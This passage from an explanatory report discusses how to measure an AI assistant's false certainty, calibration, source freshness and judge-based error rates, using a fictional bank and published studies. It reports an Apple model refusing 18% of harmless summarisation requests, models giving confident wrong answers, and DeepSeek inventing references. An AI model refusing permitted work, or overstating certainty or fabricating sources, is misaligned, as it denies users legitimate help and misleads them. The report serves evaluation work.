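The number also depends on who appears to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models a question with a possible answer and asked how confident they were that it was correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own message or as the user's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the same answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the gap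 was between 8 and 22 points.

Confidence in the four options of a multiple-choice question should add up to 100%. The average total was between about 198% and 315% for answers presented as the models' own, and between 135% and 243% for answers presented as the user's. Presenting the answer as the user's message therefore reduced overconfidence but did not remove it. The bank should probably not ask for a confidence score in the conversation where the assistant has just given the answer.

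### Wording, agreement and token probabilities

Customers rarely see a confidence score, so they have to judge from the wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on questions that left out what they referred to, as when a bank customer asks about "the overdraft fee" without naming an account. Each model asked for clarification in about a third of cases and guessed in the rest. The models hedged wrong guesses no more often than other wrong answers, and their unprompted wording barely helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. Pandey and colleagues tested 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. A classifier using all of them separated the Apple model's confident right answers from its confident wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55.

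A better signal is whether the assistant gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. With five attempts per question, this had an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on maths problems in the Apple study, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 for the best signals from a single answer. The extra attempts take time and computing power, and agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. In *Confidently Wrong*, between 15% and 23% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The most common mistake was a computation error, in which the model had the right figures in its working but reported a wrong result.

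A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a firm with access to these values can average them over an answer to estimate the model's certainty with little extra computation. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested four such averages on five models with maths and science questions. The averages were better at telling easy questions from hard ones than at telling right from wrong answers to the same question. At the bank, they might show that mortgage questions are risky without showing which mortgage answers are wrong. Digits and punctuation also scored higher than ordinary words, so an answer full of figures can look more certain than one written in prose.

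*I-CALM* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons of token-based and stated confidence found both agreement and gaps. Some disagreement is expected because the signals measure different things. Repeated answers show how stable the output is, while token probabilities show how predictable the text was, including its phrasing. A stated confidence score is text that the model has learned to write, so it may not match either.

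For an assistant that answers customers directly, the bank should base its false certainty rate on wording, since that is what can mislead a customer. The hidden signals are more useful for choosing which answers staff should check, but they are weakest at catching confident errors, which matter most here. *Confidently Wrong* evaluates a low-compute method in which the model is asked whether its own answer is true. Reviewers who checked the 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers that this method ranked as most doubtful would catch 37% of all errors but only 23% of the confident ones.

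A "probe", a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, would raise those figures to 45% and 40%. But a firm can use a probe only on a model it runs itself, and the probes lost much of their accuracy when the researcher applied them to a different set of financial questions.

### Calibration

An assistant is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, an evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

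ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total.

Suppose the bank's 760 confident answers have an average stated confidence of 93% and the 240 unsure ones have 80%, while 92.1% and 83.3% of them are actually right. The ECE is 0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 3.3, or about 1.5 percentage points, which is very good. Even so, 60 of the confident answers are wrong, because good calibration at 93% means being wrong about 7% of the time.

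The average can also hide a group of bad answers. Suppose 700 of the 760 confident answers are about ordinary accounts, with 14 of them wrong, and the other 60 are about mortgages, with 46 of them wrong. The bin as a whole is still 92.1% right and the ECE is unchanged, but about three-quarters of the confident mortgage answers are wrong. To find such a group, the bank has to calculate the rate separately for each subject.

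Anthropic's Fable 5 had a milder version of this problem in the easier condition of the data-room audit. Its confidence averaged 94.5 on the 97 answers it rated at 90 or more, and 94.8% of those were right. Its confidence averaged 86 on the 20 answers it rated in the 80s, but only 65% of those were right. Twenty answers are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results show how a large, well-calibrated bin can dominate the average.

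ECE doesn't measure how well an assistant distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. If the bank's assistant claimed 90% confidence in every answer, its ECE would be zero, because 90% of its answers are right, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone find the wrong ones. Its AUROC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A wrong answer at 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the sum before averaging, while a wrong answer at 60% adds 0.36. The Brier score therefore penalises confident mistakes heavily, but like ECE it is an average.

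An ECE is meaningful only if the report also states how the evaluator obtained the model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the same models' confidence in the same multiple-choice options in three ways. For the larger Llama 3.1 model, in its normal chat format, the ECE was 11 points when they used the probability of the word "true", 41 when they asked for a percentage and 45 when they asked for a phrase from "very low" to "very high".

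### The incentive to guess

Some of this overconfidence comes from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, that training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but raised the expected calibration error (ECE), measured from answer probabilities, by 13.1 points.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations partly to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has no information about someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so a guess earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Because a guess never scores lower than an abstention, developers who select models by their scores will tend to select models that guess.

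*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the argument that scoring models on accuracy rewards guessing. It gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, yet its accuracy score was slightly lower. The argument establishes that the incentive to guess exists, but it doesn't measure how much of a particular model's overconfidence comes from that incentive.

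The proposed remedy is to deduct points for mistakes. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points, and the model has a probability p of being right, answering scores p − L(1 − p) on average. Abstaining scores zero, so answering is better only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4, which puts the threshold at 80% confidence. It scores retrieval products by this rule without including the rule in their instructions, to measure how they behave by default.

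Kalai and colleagues instead recommend stating the rule in the question, so that a model can adapt to the stakes. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often when the rule favoured it, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, and a bank's assistant that has the right documents may do better.

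A rise in abstentions doesn't prove that a model is following the stated rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out that merely offering the reply "I abstain" in the instructions can make a model use it more. A better test is whether the answers the model still gives are right at least as often as the rule requires.

A bank can create the same incentive by accident. If it chooses between versions of its assistant by the share of customer questions each one answers correctly, it will favour the version that guesses.

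### Hedging and abstention

The false certainty rate creates an incentive to avoid sounding certain. The table compares the bank's current assistant with two altered versions. One adds a hedge such as "this may not be correct" to every answer, and the other declines every question on which the current version is unsure.

| Result on 1,000 questions | Current version | Hedges every answer | Declines when unsure |
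|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong, as a share of all questions | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| Confident and wrong, as a share of wrong answers | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Confident and wrong, as a share of confident answers | 7.9% | undefined | 7.9% |
| Questions answered | 1,000 | 1,000 | 760 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Right answers without a hedge | 700 | 0 | 700 |

The version that hedges every answer has a false certainty rate of zero with two of the denominators and an undefined rate with the third. It still makes the same 100 mistakes, and customers now have to check all 900 right answers as well. The last row shows this problem, so the bank should report both the false certainty rate and the number of right answers given without a hedge.

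The bank can also compare the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers. In the current version, 17% of hedged answers are wrong, against 7.9% of unhedged ones, so customers can take a hedge as a sign that an answer is more likely to be wrong. If the assistant hedged every answer, 10% of hedged answers would be wrong, the same as for all answers, and customers couldn't use hedges to tell which answers are less reliable. The same is true of a standard disclaimer under every answer, so reviewers shouldn't count it as a hedge.

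By declining questions, the third version avoids 40 wrong answers but also loses 200 right ones. Its false certainty rate as a share of wrong answers rises to 100%, even though it makes fewer mistakes. The bank therefore needs to report coverage too, as with the unsupported-claim rate. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) also reports coverage alongside the risk of error.

Pandey and colleagues measured this trade-off on the Apple model by withholding an answer when five attempts at a question disagreed. On 103 factual questions, confident errors fell from 59 (57%) to 5, but right answers also fell from 44 to 24. The system answered only 28% of the questions, and accuracy among the answers given rose from 43% to 83%. The 5 remaining errors were 5% of all questions but 17% of the answers that users would still see.

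Whether the assistant should decline when unsure depends on how serious a mistake would be. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4, the bank's current version scores 900 − 400 = 500, and the version that declines when unsure scores 700 − 240 = 460. Answering is better here because the unsure answers are right 83% of the time, just above the 80% needed to break even. With a penalty of 9, the scores are 0 and 160, so declining is better. The bank might therefore let the assistant give a hedged answer about branch opening hours but have it decline when it is unsure about a mortgage deadline. The version that hedges everything scores the same as the current one unless the bank counts an empty hedge as a refusal to answer.

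An overall abstention rate can hide too much caution on some requests and too little on others. The Apple model refused 18% of 310 harmless requests to summarise a text, while three comparable models refused none. Yet when Pandey and colleagues asked it 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist, it confidently answered 69%. It declined fewer than 1% of 150 ordinary control questions. The bank could build a similar test by mixing questions that its documents answer with questions about products it doesn't sell.

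## Source freshness

An answer can repeat its source exactly and still be wrong because the source is out of date. Firms measure source freshness to find such answers, but they could report at least four different quantities under that name.

| Measure | Question | Reported as |
|---|---|---|
| Source age | How long ago did someone publish or last update the source? | Time |
| In-force status | Was this version in force on the date that matters? | Yes or no |
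| Index lag | How long did a change in the rule take to reach the assistant's index? | Time |
| Superseded-source rate | How many answers relied on a version that a newer one had replaced? | Share of answers |

The assistant retrieves passages from the index, a searchable copy of the firm's documents. The relevant date is usually the day of the answer, but a customer who disputes a charge from March needs the fees that applied in March.

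### Why age is a poor guide

Age is the easiest of the four to measure, because most documents carry a date, but it doesn't reliably show whether a document is still current. Lawyers could rely on the US Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision, which required judges to defer to federal agencies, for four decades until the court overruled it in 2024. A fee table from last week is already out of date if the bank replaced it this morning.

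Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, define an "Evidence Freshness Interval" as the time between a source's last refresh and the decision that uses it. In their invented hospital example, an AI agent drafts advice from kidney test results that are 105 minutes old, and a 60-minute limit blocks the advice. They warn against adopting the 60-minute limit, which is only an illustration. They say limits have to be specific to the claim, because a recent source can be wrong and an old one can still be valid.

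At the bank, a maximum age of a few minutes makes sense for an account balance, which changes constantly. A fee table stays valid until the bank replaces it, so an age limit would reject old tables that are still valid and accept recent ones that have been replaced. For fees, the bank should instead check whether the table is still in force.

### The dates to record

Suppose the fictional bank charges £3 for a cash withdrawal abroad and raises the fee to £4 on Monday 1 June 2026. The bank needs five dates to work out which fee table an answer should have used.

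| Date | Old table (£3) | New table (£4) |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 10 March 2025 | 15 May 2026 |
| In force from | 1 April 2025 | 1 June 2026 |
| Superseded on | 1 June 2026 | Not yet |
| Indexed | 1 April 2025 | 4 June 2026 |
| Retrieved for one particular answer | 2 June 2026 | 5 June 2026 |

The index lag is three days if the bank counts from the day the new fee took effect, or 20 days if it counts from publication. Only the three-day lag affects customers. The bank could have avoided the lag by indexing the new table in May, but only if the assistant's search also used the in-force date. Otherwise the assistant might have quoted £4 while the fee was still £3.

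The superseded date is easy to miss, because someone has to go back and add it to the old table's record. It may also be the most useful date to show the model. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested four models on 50 recommendations that official sources had later reversed. Each model saw each old document with two different "current" dates, one before the reversal and one after. With dates alone, the models' answers changed only a little. When the prompt also stated when the document stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on whether the prompt gave the end date in a sentence or a table. Smaller models improved less.

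### One fee change in the logs

The new table reaches the index at noon on Thursday. From Monday until Thursday noon, the assistant tells customers that a withdrawal abroad costs £3 and links to a real page that lists that price. A reviewer who compares the claim with the linked page will label it "supported". The same answer fails a freshness check, which compares the retrieval date with the superseded date. The support check would catch the mistake only if the reviewer's own evidence set already contained the new table.

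To find the number of affected answers, the bank counts the answers on the topic during the gap and multiplies by the share that relied on the old fee:

affected answers = answers on the topic during the gap × share that gave the old fee as current

The log shows that the assistant gave 120 answers about this fee on Monday, 90 on Tuesday, 70 on Wednesday and 30 on Thursday morning, or 310 in all. Its normal rate of 400 a week would give about 200 in three and a half days, but a fee change makes customers ask about fees. Staff read a random sample of 50 answers. In 45, the assistant gave £3 as the current fee. Three others mentioned no price, and two concerned withdrawals in May, for which £3 was right. Applying the 90% rate to all 310 gives an estimate of 279 affected answers.

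The 280 wrong answers about the fee are 2.8% of the week's 10,000 answers. If the assistant gave another 190 answers about the fee between Thursday noon and Sunday, they are also 56% of the 500 answers on the topic, so a customer who asked about the fee that week was more likely than not to be told the wrong price. The 2.8% figure alone makes the problem look small. To correct what those customers were told, the bank needs the individual answers as well as the estimate.

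Index lag alone does not measure how many people an outdated page affects. A one-hour lag on mortgage rates could affect many more people than a three-day lag on a page that nobody asks about. The bank should therefore report lag together with the number of answers the assistant gave during it.

### Coding out-of-date answers

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, offers a coding scheme for such problems. It draws on a study in which 22 public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions.

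The toolkit has separate categories for "out-of-date sources" and "out-of-date information". An old source counts as out of date only if its age makes it unsuitable for answering the question. Out-of-date information means statements that may once have been true but no longer are. Another category covers sources that don't support the claim. The last column below applies the support check from the bank example to three of the toolkit's cases.

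| Answer | Toolkit category | Would a support check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot described a bird-flu vaccine trial as under way, citing a BBC page from 2006. | Out-of-date source | No |
| Copilot gave NATO 30 members instead of 32, accurately citing a 2023 story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC. | Out-of-date information | No |
| ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope in May 2025, although its cited source had the news of his death and successor. | Out-of-date information | Yes |

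The categories can overlap, and a reviewer could reasonably give the NATO answer both codes. The bank can avoid arguments about which one applies by separately recording whether each answer's source was in force and whether its claim was still true.

Both the superseded-source rate and the wrong-price rate are necessary because a superseded page can still give a correct answer. The bank's monthly account charge stayed at £5 when the withdrawal fee rose. If the assistant used the old table for 600 answers about the monthly charge before Thursday noon, those answers would be correct but would still count towards the superseded-source rate. That rate would be 8.8% for the week, although only 2.8% of answers gave a wrong price.

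### Old documents that stay in the index

An assistant can still retrieve an outdated table after the new one is indexed if the old one is still there. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses 96,124 questions built from changes to Wikipedia articles and a search engine that holds both the current and the old versions. With no preference for recent pages, the top five results included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Favouring recent pages cut the outdated figure to 50%, but also cut the current figure to 70%.

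Ouyang and colleagues then tested how an outdated passage affects answers. Given one correct passage and three irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of questions correctly and gave wrong or misleading answers to 5%. When they added one outdated passage, correct answers fell to 80% and wrong or misleading answers rose to 15%. The prompt included the current date and told the model to prefer the latest information, and each document showed when it was last modified.

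Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, but newer models can make the same mistake. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They used only questions that a model answered correctly without documents, then asked them again with one outdated document added. In one test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. With a neutral heading above the outdated document, a Llama model changed to a wrong answer in 30% of cases and a Qwen model in 37%. With an instruction to follow the document over prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Banks have good reason to include such an instruction because it discourages unsupported claims, but it also makes an outdated page more dangerous. A model may also have no correct prior knowledge of a bank's own fees.

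Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking search results by a mix of relevance and recency. This reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents up the list. For documents it controls, the bank would do better to exclude superseded versions from ordinary searches and retrieve them only for questions about the past.

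### Revised clinical guidelines

An assistant can also give partly outdated advice even after retrieving the current document. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old clinical recommendation and evidence from the guideline that revised it. Across 1,709 revisions, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. Its answers were clinically correct in 91.6% of cases, including many where it did not fully incorporate the change.

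The small model Qwen3-4B fully incorporated 58.5% of revisions and kept outdated content in 5.9% of answers. Telling it to prioritise the new evidence reduced outdated content to 4.3% of answers but barely changed how often it fully incorporated revisions. Most of its failures were therefore errors other than repeating old advice, such as omitting a condition that the new guideline had added.

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5 both to build the test and to grade it, but two clinicians also checked 300 of the answers. They judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those clinically wrong. The sample deliberately included extra cases of certain types, so these proportions don't apply to the whole test. For a hospital, the results mean that a reviewer has to check the date of the cited guideline and also compare the advice with the current text.

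Without documents to consult, a model depends on what it learned in training. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions about differences between versions of medical guidelines. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the models' training cut-off dates, so a cut-off date is a poor guide to what a model has learned.

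Guan and colleagues also asked the models what earlier guidelines had recommended. The models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidance, and adding search tools changed results by −3% to +14%. An insurer reviewing whether a patient's treatment in 2018 was appropriate would need the 2018 guideline, so it can't solve the freshness problem by deleting every old document.

### Retracted papers and overruled cases

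When a journal retracts a paper or a court overrules a case, the original text may stay the same while its status changes. An assistant that has only an old copy cannot detect the change. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. The models described 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. When they recognised a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong.

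Online tools don't reliably identify retracted articles. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight articles. Three tools designed for research didn't answer all five correctly for any article. Depending on the tool, overviews of a topic included the retracted article without a warning in 2 to 8 of the 15 cases. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some research tools use databases that their operators don't regularly update from outside records, though the study couldn't establish the cause.

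An assistant can also have a low superseded-source rate because it invents sources. For *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) wrote questions from the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in about half of the 93 answers. DeepSeek used a retracted paper only once, which would give it a far better superseded-source rate than ChatGPT-4o, but it made up references in 82 answers.

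Models can miss that a legal case has been overruled even when they are given the decision that overruled it. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases, giving them the full text of the overruling decisions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at naming every overruled case, at 73%. When the question named both cases and asked only for confirmation, GPT-5 was best, at 75%. GPT-5's score for naming the overruled cases was 82% for decisions since 1954 but 35% for those before 1882. Newer models may do better, but a firm with access to a maintained register of overruled cases has little reason to make a model work out their status.

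Legal warrant scoring already requires an authority to be good law on the relevant date. *CaseFacts* (2026), a legal fact-checking benchmark, labels outdated claims "overruled" and attaches the newer case as evidence. The bank could add a "superseded" label to its review form, with the new fee table attached. Reviewers could then separate prices that were once right from prices the assistant misread or invented, which need a different fix.

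## How judge errors and small samples distort a rate

The fictional bank's assistant makes 40,000 claims a week. At two minutes a claim, checking all of them would take more than 1,300 hours, so the bank's reviewers check 400. A judge can label all 40,000, but it makes mistakes, and when faults are rare its false alarms can outnumber the real faults.

The sensitivity of a judge that gives yes-or-no labels is the share of real faults it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound items it leaves unflagged. Suppose the bank's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and 1,067 of the week's claims are unsupported.

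| | Unsupported | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 853 | 1,947 | 2,800 |
| Not flagged | 214 | 36,986 | 37,200 |
| Total | 1,067 | 38,933 | 40,000 |

The judge flags 7% of claims, although only 2.7% are unsupported. About 70% of its flags are false alarms.

### Agreement when faults are rare

A judge can agree with human reviewers on most claims without catching any unsound ones, yet firms often use agreement to justify a judge. The bank's judge labels 94.6% of claims correctly. A judge that never flagged anything would score 97.3%, because 97.3% of the claims are sound.

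Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a real example from Meta. Two judges labelled 1,000 items, of which 83 broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of the 83 and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B has the higher simple accuracy, at 90% against 85%, even though it missed 36 violations and A missed only 20. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, can also mislead, because it can fall towards zero when one label is rare, even if the judge handles that label well.

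Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 81% for A and 75% for B. It ranks judges in the same order as Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Multiplying the real difference between two assistants' fault rates by J gives the difference between their flagged rates. The bank's judge has a J of 0.75, so if one version's fault rate is 4 points higher than another's, their flagged rates will differ by only 3 points.

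A high J doesn't make the raw flagged rate accurate. Judge A flagged 19.6% of the items and judge B flagged 11.6%, so B was closer to the true rate of 8.3%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) chose a judge by how close its flagged rate was to the true rate, then used it to decide whether products recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. The judge made 24 mistakes on 201 items, but 16 were in one direction and 8 in the other, so its overall rate was only 4 points off. Errors will keep cancelling like this only if the fault rate stays about the same. A bank that plans to correct its rate should therefore choose a judge by sensitivity and specificity.

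### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for it in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies that correction to language-model judges.

Flags come either from real faults that the judge catches or from sound items that it wrongly flags:

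flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the bank, the formula gives (0.07 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.02 / 0.75, which is about 2.7%. The numerator subtracts the 5% of claims that the judge would flag even if every claim were sound. Dividing by J corrects for the faults the judge misses and for the fact that faulty claims can't also produce false alarms. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) reverses the formula to turn a tolerable failure rate into a limit on the flagged rate for a pass rule.

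### Where the correction fails

The bank has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from claims that people have also labelled, and a small error in specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. If the true specificity is 0.94 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate falls from 2.7% to 1.4%. If it is 0.96, the rate rises to 3.9%. Changing sensitivity by ten points has less effect, and the rate is 3.1% at 0.70 and 2.4% at 0.90. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, show mathematically that a wrong false-alarm rate causes most of the bias when failures are rare.

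The formula can also give a negative rate, which is impossible. If the judge flags 4% of claims in one week, fewer than the 5% expected from false alarms alone, the corrected rate is −1.3%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a specificity of 0.968 to compare comments on scientific papers. Its correction is valid only if the judge flags at least 3.2% of pairs, and the study sets the result to zero below that. A bank that did the same should also report the negative figure, because it may mean that the specificity estimate is wrong for that week's traffic.

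Corrected rates below zero are more likely when few items have human labels. For one of Ravikumar's catalogues, the estimate of specificity was based on three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

When a judge is weak, J is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the flagged rate. At a J of 0.1, a one-point error in the flagged rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. Even a fairly good judge may not be worth correcting. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers. For the same number of human labels, counting those labels gave a more precise estimate than correcting any of the judges. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough that the corrected estimate was more precise than counting the labels.

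A judge's accuracy can also differ between subjects and between the systems it labels. Ravikumar's judge was wrong on 2.3% of film titles, 7.5% of local businesses and 21.8% of toys. A bank's judge may be better at checking monthly fees than mortgage conditions, so a single pair of error rates could give the wrong correction for both.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can distort a comparison. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers but 0.38 on Qwen's, and its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates made the result worse. It put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points, which wrongly excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each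 model removed this false confidence, but made the interval too wide to be useful. A bank takes the same risk if it measures its judge's error rates on the old version of the assistant and reuses them for the new one.

The judge may also change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared consecutive versions of three open judges on research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient than the old one. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments were specific to each proposal. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls on a fixed set of items before a firm switches judges.

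A fixed set is also useful between upgrades. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes an "anchor set" of items with permanent human labels. Because the items never change, a shift in the judge's scores on them suggests that the judge has changed. If the bank's flagged rate rises while the judge's anchor scores stay the same, the more likely cause is a change in the assistant or in customers' questions.

### Prediction-powered inference

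Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the judge without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the traffic, and the judge labels both the sample and the rest. The gap between the human and judge rates on the sample then corrects the judge's overall rate:

estimated rate = judge's rate on the traffic + human rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample

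Suppose that in a sample of 400 claims, people find 11 unsupported (2.75%) and the judge flags 30 (7.5%). If the judge flags 7% of the remaining traffic, the corrected estimate of the unsupported rate is 7 + 2.75 − 7.5, or 2.25%.

A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight:

estimated rate = human rate on the sample + weight × (judge's rate on the traffic − judge's rate on the sample)

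With a weight of 0.3, the estimate is 2.6%. A poor judge gets a weight near zero, which leaves the human rate almost unchanged. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased, and that a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the precision of each method. The table applies them to the bank's judge, with a true rate of 2.7% and a fresh random sample of 400 human-labelled claims. The margins are rough because that sample would contain only about 11 unsupported claims.

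| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.0 points |
| PPI | ±2.3 points |
| Human labels alone | ±1.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.4 points |

Two of the three methods that use the judge give less precise estimates than the human labels alone. PPI++ improves precision, but only about as much as another 110 human labels would, mainly because of the judge's false alarms. If the judge's specificity were 0.99, PPI++ with the 400 human labels would be about as precise as 860 human labels alone.

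Chen and colleagues also proved that, in large samples, plain PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. They then tested the methods on people's votes comparing pairs of chatbots, with 40 to 50 human labels in each test. The judges were weak, and the 90% intervals from Rogan–Gladen averaged 76 to 96 points wide, which is almost useless. Those from PPI++ averaged 27 to 30 points.

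Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because PPI gives wrong estimates when the fault rate in the labelled sample differs from the rate in the traffic. Suppose the bank reuses last month's labels, but the true rate has since risen from 2.7% to 10% and the judge now flags 12.5% of claims. Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 10%, plain PPI gives 8.2% and PPI++ gives only 4.3%. PPI++ is the most precise method when the labels are fresh, but it has the largest error here because it relies most on the fault rate in the old human labels.

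Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer in the example only because the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay constant, and Fiedler's results show that they may vary. For its weekly rate, the bank should label a fresh random sample and use PPI++. If only older labels are available, Rogan–Gladen is more suitable, but the bank should treat the result as rough. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for deciding in advance how many human labels to collect.

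Shen and colleagues offer another method, which estimates the fault rate and the judge's error rates together but keeps the error rates within plausible limits. This makes the estimates slightly biased but more stable. In their tests, it reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they estimated the rates separately for different levels of judge confidence. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

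### An ordering agent whose gate flagged nothing

None of these corrections helps if the firm's automated check does not use the judge's findings. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes this problem in an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. This is a single deployment outside regulated services, but a bank could easily set up its checks in the same way.

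The researchers tested the agent for a Singapore coffee brand, using software to play the customers in English and Mandarin. A judge scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate gate decided whether the conversation passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same transcripts.

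Across 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes, and 114 of them concerned the shopping cart or the step where a customer confirms an order. The scoring scheme had no category for either, so the judge filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy partway through an order and asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would first check the cart for dairy, but the judge filed this type of failure under "brand voice" too.

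Better categories alone would not have changed the verdict, because the gate didn't use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate reported 121 failures, and in all of them the agent had not responded.

The gate's zero is therefore weak evidence about the judge's own sensitivity. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the 220 conversations, but nobody measured how many of those notes were correct, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. Zhang and colleagues expect new categories to fix many of the labels. They also expect the judge to keep missing faults that are visible only by comparing several turns, such as an item in the cart that the customer didn't request. They haven't tested either prediction.

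The Rogan–Gladen formula also fails when the flagged rate is zero. The corrected rate is zero if specificity is perfect and negative if specificity is any lower. No one could have estimated the number of defects from the gate's results alone.

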